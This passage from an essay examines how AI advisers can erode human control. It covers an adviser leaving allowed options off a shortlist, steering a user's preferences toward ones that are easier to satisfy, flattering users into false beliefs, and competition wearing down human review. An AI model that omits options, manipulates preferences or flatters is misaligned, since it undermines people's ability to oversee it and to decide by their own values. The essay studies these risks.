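Caring more about her staff wouldn't help much. If she gave welfare a weight of 0.7 and speed 0.3, she would prefer B (5.2) to C (5.0) and A (4.8). She might even feel she had overruled her adviser on principle. But D would have scored 7.1. Her values would have changed which plan she signed, so the decision would count towards her value sensitivity, yet she would still have missed by far the best plan for her.

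The adviser doesn't have to misjudge her badly to leave D off the list. If *w* is the weight on speed, D ranks below B when 8*w* + 4(1 − *w*) > 5*w* + 8(1 − *w*), which happens when *w* is above 4/7, or about 0.57. An adviser that estimated her weight on speed at 0.58, when it was 0.5, would still have done so.

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Towards Selection as Power*, give a formal account of what the adviser controls here. They work at the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander. In their notation, *Y* is the set of all actions that the outside rules allow, and *S* is the smaller set that the AI system shows to the person deciding, together with its reasons for each option. A selection function takes the system's internal state *C* and the context *X*, and returns some subset of *Y*:

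𝒮: (*C*, *X*) → 𝒫(*Y*),

where 𝒫(*Y*) is the collection of all subsets of *Y*. For the furniture maker, *Y* contains A, B, C and D, while *S* contains only A, B and C. The adviser's belief about her weights is part of *C*.

A system has selection power when it alone controls this function. It can leave out options that the rules allow, score them so that some are more likely to appear, or word the reasons to favour one. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz therefore measure a system's autonomy separately for thinking, selecting and acting. The furniture maker still controls action, since nothing happens until she signs, but she has handed selection entirely to the system and may not realise it.

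Most of de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz's paper concerns a system that exploits any freedom it has to raise its own score, which the furniture adviser would not do. But they also say that a well-aligned agent can bias outcomes by omitting alternatives. They call it "cosmetic alignment" when every option on the list passes every check and the results still drift from what the principal intended. They claim that selection is often the main source of risk, but they limit this claim to regulated, high-stakes fields where decisions are hard to undo.

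An adviser can select options without taking control away from the principal. Selecting is the adviser's job. If there were 4,000 possible plans, a complete list would be useless to her, and a human manager would also bring her three. This list was still a problem because it depended on weights she had never given. She could have corrected them in a minute if she had known they were there.

### Where the adviser's weights come from

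The adviser might have inferred the 0.7 weight from her signatures on earlier plans, or the weight might have come from the company that built the adviser. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a firm using a commercial AI system inherits value judgements that it can neither see nor renegotiate. The vendor sets the system's priorities in training, and the firm's instructions and the user's questions can change its recommendations only within the limits the vendor has set.

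The behavioural feasible set is the range of recommendations that remain within reach. Suppose a system recommends the cautious one of two options with probability *p*₀ when the question is neutrally worded, and *p*₀ is at least one half. Park assumes that a change of wording can move its behaviour only a limited distance from there, and writes κ for that limit. He measures the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. To make the system favour the other option, κ must be at least

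½ ln[1 / (4*p*₀(1 − *p*₀))].

This threshold is zero when the system has no preference, about 0.51 when it recommends the cautious option 90% of the time, and about 1.61 when it does so 99% of the time. A system that starts with a stronger preference needs more latitude to change it.

Park tested four models on 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination in a food product is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can keep producing while it monitors the contamination or halt production to find the source. He asked each question 50 times in neutral wording, then 50 times with each of three added pressures: duty to shareholders, a looming bankruptcy, and competition from rivals. He counted a reversal when a model that had favoured the cautious option in neutral wording mostly recommended the other one under pressure.

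One comparison covered Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, before and after the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Before this training, the model favoured the cautious option in 10 of the 20 dilemmas, and pressure reversed its recommendation in 67% of those cases. Afterwards, it favoured the cautious option in 19 dilemmas, and pressure reversed its recommendation in 9% of cases. Small commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic chose the cautious option every time when the dilemmas were worded neutrally, and pressure reversed their recommendations in 25% and 1.7% of cases respectively.

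Many people would be glad to have an adviser that won't recommend shipping suspect food just because the firm is short of money. The test is also mild, since Park deliberately kept the prompts simple. An owner who explained her circumstances at length might change the advice more than the one sentence about bankruptcy did.

His other experiment bears more directly on the missing plan D. He asked the two versions of Llama to rank shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight decisions, such as where to cut costs. The raw model put shareholders first in 69% of its rankings and customers first in 8%. After training, the figures were 28% for shareholders and 42% for customers. The trained model weighted the five almost as unevenly as before, so training had replaced one set of priorities with another instead of making the model neutral. An owner who doesn't say what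 she cares about will still get a recommendation based on somebody's priorities. Ben's position now looks less safe, because the "typical owner" his adviser assumed he was may owe more to a vendor's training than to any survey of owners.

Park also suggests, without testing it, that firms might welcome this because an adviser that rules out some options settles arguments. If the furniture maker and her husband disagree about how hard to work the staff, a shortlist without plan D spares them the quarrel. They may then bring the adviser more of their disagreements and get out of practice at settling them on their own.

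### What a summary can give back

Showing the principal every plan would solve the problem only if she could assess them. A plan with 10 parts has 45 pairs of parts that might affect each other, and a plan with 40 parts has 780. At one minute per pair, checking the larger plan would take her 13 hours, so she will read a summary instead.

A good summary can restore much of the principal's control. Her job is to say which consequences she prefers, which she can do without inspecting 780 pairs. If she learns from the summary that plan D means slower orders but no night shifts, she can compare it with plan A as well as anyone could.

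But the summary has to be true and mention what she cares about. Suppose the adviser's welfare score is an average of pay, hours and safety, but she cares most that her twelve neighbours keep working together. Plan D might split them between two sites and still score 8. If two plans have the same summary, a person who sees only summaries can't prefer one for a reason the summary omits. She could ask about the neighbours, but only if it occurs to her that the plan might affect them.

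Asking for an explanation helps most when the answer is easier to check than to find. She may be unable to work out the shortest delivery route, but she can add up the miles on the one the adviser proposes and compare the total with that of her own route. If the adviser explains why customers will want oak next year, she can only judge whether the explanation sounds right, and the wrong explanations from Shaw and Nave's chatbot often sounded right. A longer explanation might give her more to check, or it might only make her feel more convinced.

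She may also come away thinking she understands the plan. Messeri and Crockett (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that AI tools can exploit the limits of scientists' thinking and produce "illusions of understanding", in which scientists believe they understand more about the world than they do. Huxley's *AI traps and illusions*, a magazine summary of their argument, lists illusions of depth, breadth and objectivity.

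People with an illusion of depth mistake the AI's knowledge for their own. The furniture maker might repeat the adviser's case for oak to her bank and believe that she knows the timber market. Scientists with an illusion of breadth drift towards the questions that AI tools can handle and overlook the rest. The furniture maker might similarly assume that A, B and C are all her firm's options. She would have an illusion of objectivity if she treated the welfare score as a plain measurement and forgot that somebody had to decide what to include in it.

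Messeri and Crockett fear that science will "produce more but understand less". Their argument is about research, and they report no experiment showing how common the illusions are. But the argument fits the extra confidence that Shaw and Nave's participants got from an unreliable chatbot. It also gives a reason to doubt summaries in particular. A person who knows she is lost can ask for help, but a clear summary may remove that feeling without removing its cause.

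Some decisions can't be summarized at all. If the furniture maker asks whether to sell the firm and retire, the adviser can estimate the price, her pension and how long her savings will last. It can't tell her what she will care about after a year without the firm, and she doesn't know either. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) discusses such choices using the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's idea of "opting". A person opts when they take on a change that will transform their life and is hard to reverse, fully aware of the life they are giving up. Ullmann-Margalit contrasted this with drifting, in which a person ends up in a new life through inertia or because one step of a procedure led to the next.

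Ji distinguishes opting from picking an option from a list, and holds that a person can drift even while choosing from a long list. A score or a probability can make a future look more settled than it is. Ji's example is a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make the subject valuable, while AI is also changing the junior jobs the student hopes to get. The argument is philosophical. A confident bank manager could mislead the furniture maker about retirement in the same way, but she would probably argue with the manager, whereas she has signed everything the adviser has sent her.

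### When the adviser's terms become her own

So far the furniture maker has known what she wanted, even when she couldn't see how to get it, but what she wants may change. After several years of plans that the adviser scores mainly for speed, she may come to think of a good week as one with fast deliveries. This can happen without anyone persuading her, because she talks to the adviser more than to her foreman, and her conversations with the adviser are about delivery times.

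*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how this might look in practice. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentic to her values, or her actions don't fit her values. Values here are the deeper principles that guide a person across many situations.

In their example, someone must decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might distort his beliefs by leading him to think the forest is scrubland. He might know the facts but absorb the view that economic needs should come first. Or he might keep his facts and values straight but run out of time and send a public comment, drafted by the AI, that doesn't express his position. This last case is the closest to the furniture maker's signatures.

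Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, Claude models read the conversations and rated each relevant one for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential was rare. It was most common for beliefs, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. It was rarer for value judgements and for actions, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations.

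With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% in those about health, and below 1% in those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. People seem to hand over more to Claude when they ask about relationships than when they ask about software. In one common pattern, users had Claude write complete messages to partners or relatives and seemed to send them unchanged. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

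Many of the study's findings concern bad advice. Claude most commonly distorted users' beliefs through flattery, by agreeing with their fantasies of persecution or divine identity. The furniture maker's adviser is well informed and doesn't just tell her what she wants to hear. The ratings for value judgements and actions are more relevant to her, because they depend on how much a person delegates, regardless of whether the advice is bad.

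That also limits what those ratings can show. Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for disempowerment because a transcript rarely reveals a person's real values or what she did next. They compare it to the potential in any visit to a doctor, who controls the patient's treatment and much of what she knows about her health but usually acts in her interest. They say that deference is not in itself disempowering. A severe rating for action means that a user outsources many decisions across different parts of life, so Ana and Ben might get similar ratings, even though Ana's values affect what happens in her firm and Ben's don't.

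They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, and found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018%. They found no distorted value judgements, but warn against concluding that there were none. Their method looks for people who express regret or act on a false belief within a single conversation. A person whose values have slowly moved towards her adviser's has nothing to regret. If the furniture maker now sincerely prefers speed, she would say so in every conversation, and their method could not detect that she once thought otherwise.

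### What people approve of

The study also looked at a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Users approved of those with moderate or severe potential more often than average, whether the potential concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. Approval was well below average when the conversation contained signs that the user had judged or acted against her own values. It remained above average when there were signs that she had come to believe something false, presumably because she didn't know it was false.

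Companies that train assistants to win approval might therefore be training them to take over more of people's decisions. Sharma and colleagues tested a weaker version of this worry. They took a model that Anthropic uses to predict which answers are helpful, honest and harmless, and used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts. Choosing by its scores did not much change how common disempowering answers were. So this kind of training may not make the problem worse, but it can't be relied on to fix it. The ratings may also reflect an ordinary and legitimate wish to let somebody else decide.

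People don't simply want an adviser that agrees with them, however. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values, and then eight everyday dilemmas with three AI advisers to choose from. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare for a work presentation. Take a participant who cares more about looking after people than about achievement:

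- One adviser tells her to go, because being there shows that she cares. It shares both her decision and her reasons.
- Another tells her to go because keeping her word will strengthen her reputation. It shares her decision but not her reasons.
- The third tells her to stay at home, because looking after a friendship means not overstretching herself. It shares her reasons but not her decision.

When people chose which adviser to ask, they picked the third kind 40% of the time, the one that agreed on everything 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time. Those who picked the third kind may have wanted an alternative that still took account of their values. Such an adviser could have helped the furniture maker by arguing for plan D on grounds she already accepted.

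A more ordinary explanation is possible. The researchers inferred each person's "own" decision from the questionnaire instead of asking for it. Some people who cared a great deal about their friends may still have wanted to stay at home, so they may have picked the third adviser because it agreed with them after all.

The preference also faded when people imagined giving the same advisers new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job applicants, and no adviser was clearly ahead. People's willingness to use any adviser changed more. They turned down all three in 12% of choices when the adviser would only be consulted, and in 38% when it would act for them on the same tasks. People with stronger values were more likely to decline even a consultation. The choices were hypothetical and took about twenty minutes, so they can't show how two years of good results would affect that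 reluctance.

### Aligned with which wishes?

Suppose the furniture maker's weight on speed has risen from 0.5 to 0.7 after years of the adviser's shortlists. By her present weights plan A scores 7.2 and plan D only 5.9, so she would choose A even if she saw all four plans. The adviser is doing what she wants, and it is tracking her reasons, because its recommendations would change if she changed her mind again and said so. But its guess about her was wrong at first, and nobody corrected it. The guess is right now because she has changed to fit it.

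Christiano's definition of alignment doesn't help here, because it doesn't specify *when* a person has to want what the AI is trying to do for her. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that many alignment methods treat values as fixed, either by adopting one set of values as a permanent target or by aiming at whatever preferences the system currently infers. Neither approach accounts for an adviser that helped form the preferences it aims at.

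*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) gives a mathematical model of how an AI can change a person's preferences. Researchers often model an AI's choices as a Markov decision process, in which the AI moves from state to state and a fixed reward function scores each step. The paper replaces that function with a family of reward functions, written *R*<sub>θ</sub>, where θ stands for the person's preferences at the time. The AI's actions can change θ, so the same step may be good according to the person's current preferences and bad according to their later ones.

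For the furniture maker, θ is the weight she gives to speed. Suppose the adviser can either show her plan D now, which leaves that weight at 0.5, or keep showing her plans like A, which raises it to 0.7.

| | Scored by the wishes she starts with | Scored by the wishes she ends with |
|---|---|---|
| She sees D, chooses it and stays at 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| She sees only plans like A and moves to 0.7 | 6.0 | 7.2 |

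An adviser that aims to maximise her satisfaction should change her, because 7.2 is more than 6.5. It would need no selfish motive to do so. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* reports that Carroll and colleagues showed in 2022 that recommender systems can gain an incentive to move people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. The comparison is shaky, though, because it assumes that a point of satisfaction means the same to her before and after the change, and no measurement could establish that.

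An adviser that scores every outcome by her initial wishes has no incentive to change them, but it also ignores changes she makes for good reasons. She might learn that most of her staff would welcome night shifts at higher pay, and sensibly care less about avoiding them. The adviser would go on protecting the staff from shifts that most of them wanted. It might even have a reason not to tell her what they want, since the news would lead her away from her old wishes.

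A very cautious adviser that tried to have no influence on the person it advises would have to say very little, because any shortlist, summary or answer might influence them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight natural ways to define alignment when preferences can change, and found that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical.

We seem to need a way to tell good changes from bad ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes this distinction for moral preferences. An AI should follow a person's later choices if they reflect her considered views, but it may be right to ignore a change that happened because she stopped thinking through the information in front of her. On this account, the cause of the change matters more than its direction. The furniture maker would have a good reason to care more about speed if she had learned what her staff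 want, but not if she had just never seen a plan like D.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) doubts that people have a set of uninfluenced preferences to protect. It argues that people form their preferences partly through the technologies and institutions they live with, so designers should measure and govern an AI's influence on that process instead of matching preferences as they stand. This seems realistic, but somebody still has to judge which influences are acceptable. If the adviser judges, it decides which of the furniture maker's changes of mind to take seriously, which is an especially strange decision to hand over. If she judges for herself, she relies on values the adviser may have helped to change.

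She still has sources other than the adviser. Her foreman may tell her that the workshop used to be a happier place, or she may find the account of her aims that she wrote two years ago and be surprised by it. Neither would prove that her new wishes are wrong, but either would let her compare them with her old ones and decide which she prefers. The adviser's lists and her own satisfaction with them would not have given her that chance.

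### Losses that leave her in charge

In an ordinary division of labour, people can lose a skill without being disempowered. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting a satellite-navigation device. Her behaviour has changed, but she still knows where she is and can still go where she wants. In their view, losing a skill disempowers a person only when she needs that skill to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to her or to act on it.

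By that standard, the furniture maker can safely forget a lot. If she no longer knows the price of ash or how to plan a delivery route, she is like the navigator, as long as the adviser gets these right. The same goes for most of the 780 pairs in a complicated plan. A business owner who insisted on understanding all of them would have no time left to decide the aims of the business.

The comparison works less well for plan D. A satellite-navigation device finds a route to a destination the driver has typed in, and she can see whether she has arrived. The adviser was more like a device that offered three destinations and left out the fourth. The furniture maker could easily reach any of the three and never learn that she would have preferred the fourth. She had lost knowledge about her options that she needed to act on her values.

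Changes in her values are harder to judge by this standard, because people's values always come partly from others. Before she had an adviser, the furniture maker got her idea of a good business from her father, her customers and a trade magazine, and nobody would say that they ran her firm. If she now cares more about speed because she has seen how fast delivery affects her customers, the adviser's influence is no more improper than the magazine's was. But those earlier influences conflicted, so she had to work out her own view. Now she has a single adviser that is usually right and has drawn up her lists for two years, so she may have less need to do that.

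## Why competition penalises people who take time to decide

Suppose the furniture maker decides to read each recommendation properly again, discuss it with her foreman and compare it with the aims she wrote down two years ago. A rival with a similar adviser approves every recommendation the morning it arrives. When a hotel asks both firms to quote for forty wardrobes, he sends his quote while she is still reading hers.

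The table shows what each firm gets, hers first. The numbers are invented and cover everything the owners care about, including any pleasure they take in running their own firms.

| | He deliberates | He defers |
|---|---|---|
| She deliberates | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| She defers | 12, 5 | 8, 8 |

If he deliberates, she gets 12 by deferring and 10 by deliberating. If he defers, she gets 8 by deferring and 5 by deliberating. Whatever he does, she does better by deferring, and the same is true for him. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both defer and get 8, although each would have got 10 if both had deliberated.

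The result depends on how much firms gain from speed. Suppose thinking things through is worth 2 to each owner, a firm gains 4 by being faster than its rival, and it loses 5 by being slower. The whole payoff table follows from these figures and the 8 that each owner gets when both defer. Deferring is always the better choice because 4 and 5 are both greater than 2. If thinking were worth 4.5, each owner would deliberate if the other did (12.5 against 12) but defer if the other deferred (7.5 against 8). If it were worth more than 5, both would deliberate whatever the other did. Customers who will wait three months for a handmade table hardly reward speed, whereas a shop that competes on hourly online prices may lose sales within minutes.

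There is no dilemma if the adviser is so good that the owners' own thinking only introduces mistakes, and neither owner enjoys running a firm. Both then get what they want by deferring. The game is a problem only for people who would like to deliberate if their rivals did too.

Such owners could each promise to deliberate until the other stopped. Breaking the promise would gain an owner 2 in the first year and lose her 2 in every later year, so she would keep it if she gave each year at least half the weight of the year before. But neither owner could tell whether the other was keeping the promise, since a signature looks the same whether or not anyone thought first. A regulator that fined firms for deferring would have the same difficulty. Correspondence chess, in which players send each other moves from a distance, had this problem with computers. The Washington Times (2016) reported that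 the organisers of its world championship had found it practically impossible to police the players and had let them use chess programs.

An owner who deliberates on principle may go out of business. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand AI systems substantial control, possibly until they can't compete at all. Most of the surviving firms would then defer, even if no owner had changed her mind about deliberating. Kulveit and colleagues argue this from market incentives and don't measure the disadvantage. It is probably small for an owner who gets only two recommendations a week.

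### Two hundred recommendations a day

The furniture maker could study her two weekly recommendations in half an hour, at fifteen minutes each. But suppose her rival lets his adviser handle every quote, delivery slot and timber order, and she has to do the same to keep up. She now gets 200 recommendations a day. Studying them all would take 50 hours, and she could study only 32 in an eight-hour day. If she insisted on studying every one before it took effect, 840 would be waiting at the end of a five-day week, another 26 days' work.

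More realistically, she would study 32 and approve the other 168 without studying them, or give all 200 less than two and a half minutes each. If she chose the 32 at random and caught every mistake in them, her detection rate would be 16%, not much better than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. The testers could have been more attentive, but she could improve only by reading more, because she already catches every mistake in what she reads. Studying the other 168 would take more than five extra full-time staff, whom her rival doesn't have to pay. At 1,000 recommendations a day, her best possible rate on her own would fall to 3.2%.

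She can still make decisions that cover many cases at once. Fifteen minutes spent setting the discount for regular customers may settle fifty quotes, and managers with large staffs already work this way. But her rule will fit some cases badly. Only the adviser sees those cases, so she depends on it to recognise the exceptions and bring them to her.

### A company that set out to double its output

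In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. He measured output by counting merged pull requests, proposed changes to the company's code that a colleague normally reviews before they are merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests and the work of 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

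The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
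| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The reviewers hadn't become lazy. By a rough calculation from these figures, people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, while the number without any human comment quadrupled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the records can't show which.

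People who did review carefully also delayed the work. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a human comment took more than about 63 hours from first draft to completion. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays shrank again only because a smaller share of the work went through careful review, which He et al. describe as "routing work around human review".

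They found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers reversed did not rise, and the share they merged fell only slightly. If working software was all that mattered, the company may have lost little by reading less of the code. But these measures can miss hidden defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain later. The company's target counted only merged changes, so it reflected the extra speed but not the decline in reading.

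The pressure in this case came from an executive's target instead of a rival firm, and the study covers one company that was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on what its engineers spent on it. Other research suggests the bottleneck is common. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that developers blamed AI-assisted work for fatigue and for shallow or skipped reviews. In its survey, developers who used AI to help with reviews did not find it easier to keep up.

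Some reviewers work harder on AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review when AI had written the code. It also cites a finding that many AI-written pull requests get no review, and that the people involved often steer the AI instead of independently checking its work. Steering can give a person at least as much control as checking, because someone who tells the AI to solve a different problem changes more than someone who reads every line and approves the code as it is.

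### What a banker added

A firm could still compete while people made its decisions slowly if those decisions were better than the AI's, or if customers valued them enough. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities at a large German savings bank that was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans.

In one experiment, an AI system trained to predict which borrowers would default was right 73% of the time. Twenty-seven bankers then judged ten loans each, saw the AI's risk assessment, and made the final recommendation on whether to invest. They departed from what the AI would have recommended in 30% of cases. Their recommendations were about as accurate as the AI's alone, with a difference of three percentage points that could easily have been chance. With so few bankers, the experiment can't rule out a modest gain or loss.

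The bankers had little to add because they saw the same seven facts about each loan that the AI used, and they took about ten minutes to judge all ten loans twice. A furniture maker is better placed to improve on her AI adviser's advice if she spends a week on a decision and knows things about herself that the adviser doesn't.

Yang and colleagues then gave 130 customers €100 to invest or keep for each of ten loans, with a chance that one of their decisions would count for real money. Some received the AI's advice, and others received the bankers' advice, with or without being told that the bankers had used AI. After adjustment for differences in the advice, customers followed a banker working with AI 15.5 percentage points more often than they followed the AI alone. They earned more as a result.

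Customers who heard only about a banker followed the advice about as much as those who heard about a banker and a machine, so the combination apparently did not persuade them. A further online experiment suggested that people followed the advice because of emotional trust in the adviser, and Yang and colleagues found no evidence that people expected the advice to be better.

This could make human involvement profitable in the two-firm game if customers who follow a banker's advice more readily would also choose a bank that has bankers. But the customers couldn't see how much thought the banker had given a loan. A bank could presumably have reassured them just as well with someone who signed whatever the AI produced, so a firm may benefit from customers' trust by keeping a person, whether or not it lets her decide.

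### How the human contribution faded in chess

In 1998, the former world champion Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which players could consult a computer program during the game. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), teams of people and programs, known as centaurs, did better than the best humans and the best machines alone in a series of "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008. The players said they had learned where their own judgement was better than the program's, even though the program was already stronger than any human.

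This advantage shrank as the programs improved. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) cites a comparison by Krakowski and colleagues of human, centaur and program-only tournaments. Once strong programs were involved, a player's own chess ability predicted results less well, and skill in choosing and tuning the programs became more important. When a program is far stronger than the person using it, she becomes what Ciancarini and Pareschi call an "asymmetric error channel", with few chances to improve its move and many to spoil it.

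They separate two claims that people often run together. If *P*(*H*) is how well the human does alone, *P*(*A*) how well the AI does alone and *P*(*H* + *A*) how well they do together, then

augmentation = *P*(*H* + *A*) − *P*(*H*),

synergy = *P*(*H* + *A*) − max{*P*(*H*), *P*(*A*)}.

In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters with the 85% accurate system did two percentage points better than recruiters without AI, but eleven points worse than the system alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi report that a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern. On average, AI help improved people's performance, but people with AI did not outperform the better of the person or the AI working alone. A firm that wants only results can therefore accept that AI helps its staff and still question why it needs them.

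Correspondence chess shows that having more time doesn't always help. Its players may use computers and take days or weeks over a move, according to The Spectator Australia. Before strong programs existed, the best players could win by wide margins. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field, according to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. In 2016 the new champion, Leonardo Ljubicic, told The Washington Times that nobody could achieve a significant result without chess programs and databases. These players had the time to deliberate that the furniture maker lacks, but they still needed computers to compete.

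The article on correspondence chess treats the game as an early warning for accountants, doctors and lawyers. The comparison holds for factual questions, such as which timber will warp, where an adviser may become so much better than the person it advises that she can only hinder it. It doesn't extend to questions about aims, because every chess player wants to win and the program can't misjudge that. Ciancarini and Pareschi themselves expect people to remain useful in setting objectives and handling exceptions after they can no longer improve individual moves.

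### When the firm needs only a signature

Competition may also weaken a principal's right to decide. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because the institutions need them. People influence institutions explicitly, by voting, striking or buying elsewhere. They also influence them without trying, because a state or company that depends on people's work and thinking has to keep them willing to contribute. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to look after them, and it would have less reason if its funding came from taxes on AI profits.

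The furniture maker's signature gives her explicit influence. For twenty years she also had influence because only she knew which customers paid late and which designs sold. Her foreman and her bank had to consult her, and to get her help they had to take some account of what she wanted. If the adviser now knows all this, the foreman and the bank need her only to sign. When she is slow, they may suggest letting orders under £5,000 go through without her signature, and later raising the limit to £20,000. Each change would be reasonable, and nobody would be trying to take the firm from her.

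The owner of a firm is better protected than most people whose job is to approve decisions. The law lets her keep the firm even if she contributes nothing to it, whereas a company that employs a manager only to approve an AI's recommendations could save the manager's salary and a day's delay by removing the approval step. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies may stop training people for work they expect AI to take over. The owner's daughter might then inherit the right to make the firm's decisions without having learned how to make them.

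Many people have rights that don't depend on their being useful. Pensioners and shareholders do no work for the companies they own, but the courts still protect them. Kulveit and colleagues answer that these protections depend on other institutions, which face the same pressure. Companies that profit from replacing people could spend some of their profits on changing the law and public opinion. This is a forecast about a whole society, with no precedent to test it against. If the furniture maker were the only person who merely approved things, the courts would protect her. The argument gets stronger as more of the people who run courts, parliaments and banks also merely approve things.

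### Letting the AI compete while people think

Paul Christiano has proposed a way for people to keep the speed of an AI adviser and still take time to think. He separates deliberation, which includes working out what we want, learning about the world and settling disagreements, from competition, which includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. He suggests "decoupling" the two. Aligned AI systems would compete on people's behalf and keep them safe, while people took as long as they liked to decide what they wanted. People would then tell their AIs how to use the resulting money and influence. Pausing competition until people had finished deliberating could also protect deliberation, but they would have to stop any economic development that might give someone an advantage later.

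Under this plan, the furniture maker's adviser would keep up with her rival on quotes while she spent a year considering whether to expand, sell up or work three days a week. Her thinking would no longer slow the firm down, so it would not put her at a disadvantage in the two-firm game. She might approve everything the adviser proposed that year and still control the firm's purpose, provided that the adviser changed course once she made up her mind.

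Some competitive moves settle the question she is still thinking about. If closing the workshop where her neighbours work would save the most money, an adviser that closes it makes her richer but takes away the choice of keeping it open. An adviser that keeps it open gives her rival some advantage. To keep her competitive while leaving her choices open, an adviser would have to know which options she might later want and how much she would value them, and she may not know that herself yet.

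Christiano doesn't expect deliberation to be completely separated from competition. People need to hear one another's arguments to think well, but those conversations also let them manipulate each other. Waiting can also prevent a fair bargain. Two people might agree to treat each other well while neither knows whose AI will do better, but if they talk slowly while their AIs compete quickly, one of them may be far ahead before they agree on anything.

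His best guess, which he thought unlikely to be exactly right, was that people would first make quick agreements to stop the slow ones from falling too far behind, then take years or decades to deliberate. The two furniture makers failed to make such an agreement because neither could check on the other. *Types of Handoff to AIs* suggests that suitably trained AIs could enforce agreements that people don't trust each other to keep. That might solve the owners' problem, but they would also be handing enforcement over to AIs.

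Wei Dai, who has long written about these problems on the forum LessWrong, objected that competition may be the reason people deliberate as well as they do. In his account, modern standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because societies that had them conquered others, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest and catch up in living standards. Without that pressure, people's ways of thinking might drift or decay, and nobody knows how to prevent it. He guessed that bad deliberation could easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value.

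Christiano had already conceded part of this, calling competition a "sanity-check" on deliberation and the prospect of losing it scary. A community with bad habits of reasoning normally loses ground to communities with more accurate beliefs, but if its AIs protected it, it could keep its resources however wrong its beliefs became.

He replied that he and Dai disagreed about how many people would go wrong, and that he saw little evidence of societies getting permanently worse at thinking. He estimated a loss of about 10% from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, perhaps half of which competition would prevent. He estimated another 10% loss from harder mistakes that competition mostly wouldn't fix. Dai answered that nobody could have direct evidence of permanent decline, and pointed to what he saw as severe decline in the political arguments around him. Neither man derived his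 percentages from data.

Dai's objection seems stronger for beliefs about facts than for aims. The furniture maker used to learn from a bad season that customers didn't want oak, and if her adviser shields her from bad seasons, she may go on believing that customers want it. But she never learned from competition what she owed her neighbours, and if anything it gave her reasons to stop thinking about them. Christiano also hopes that people could keep some safer forms of competition. For example, countries might compete to be good places to live without competing at war.

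### People who stay in the loop too long

Competition gives firms a reason to stop deliberating too early, whereas Kokotajlo expects powerful people to hand over decisions to AIs too late. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project foresee an awkward period in which AI systems are already powerful enough to take over, but people still slow down decisions that the AIs would make faster and better. If the AI adviser is aligned, there is no danger of a takeover, but the delay is still a disadvantage.

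Waiting for a person's approval can be expensive. Suppose it delays each of 1,000 recommendations by a day, each delay costs £50, and 5 of the recommendations are bad. A reviewer who catches 14% of the bad ones prevents an average of 0.7 mistakes for £50,000, so the wait is worthwhile only if a mistake costs more than about £71,000. Even if the reviewer caught all five, a mistake would have to cost more than £10,000. Mispricing a wardrobe would never cost that much, but selling the firm to the wrong buyer might. In a hospital, where the essay imagines an AI that is more competent than the doctors and nurses, any harm from the delay would fall on patients.

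Both predictions could be right about different organisations. A software company with a target to meet has a strong incentive to drop human review. A government department with no rival can require a signature for years after the signature has stopped improving anything, because the people waiting for it can't go elsewhere. One reader of the essay expected competition to tempt people to cut back on checks and balances, just as people may give a leader more power in exchange for more efficient public services.

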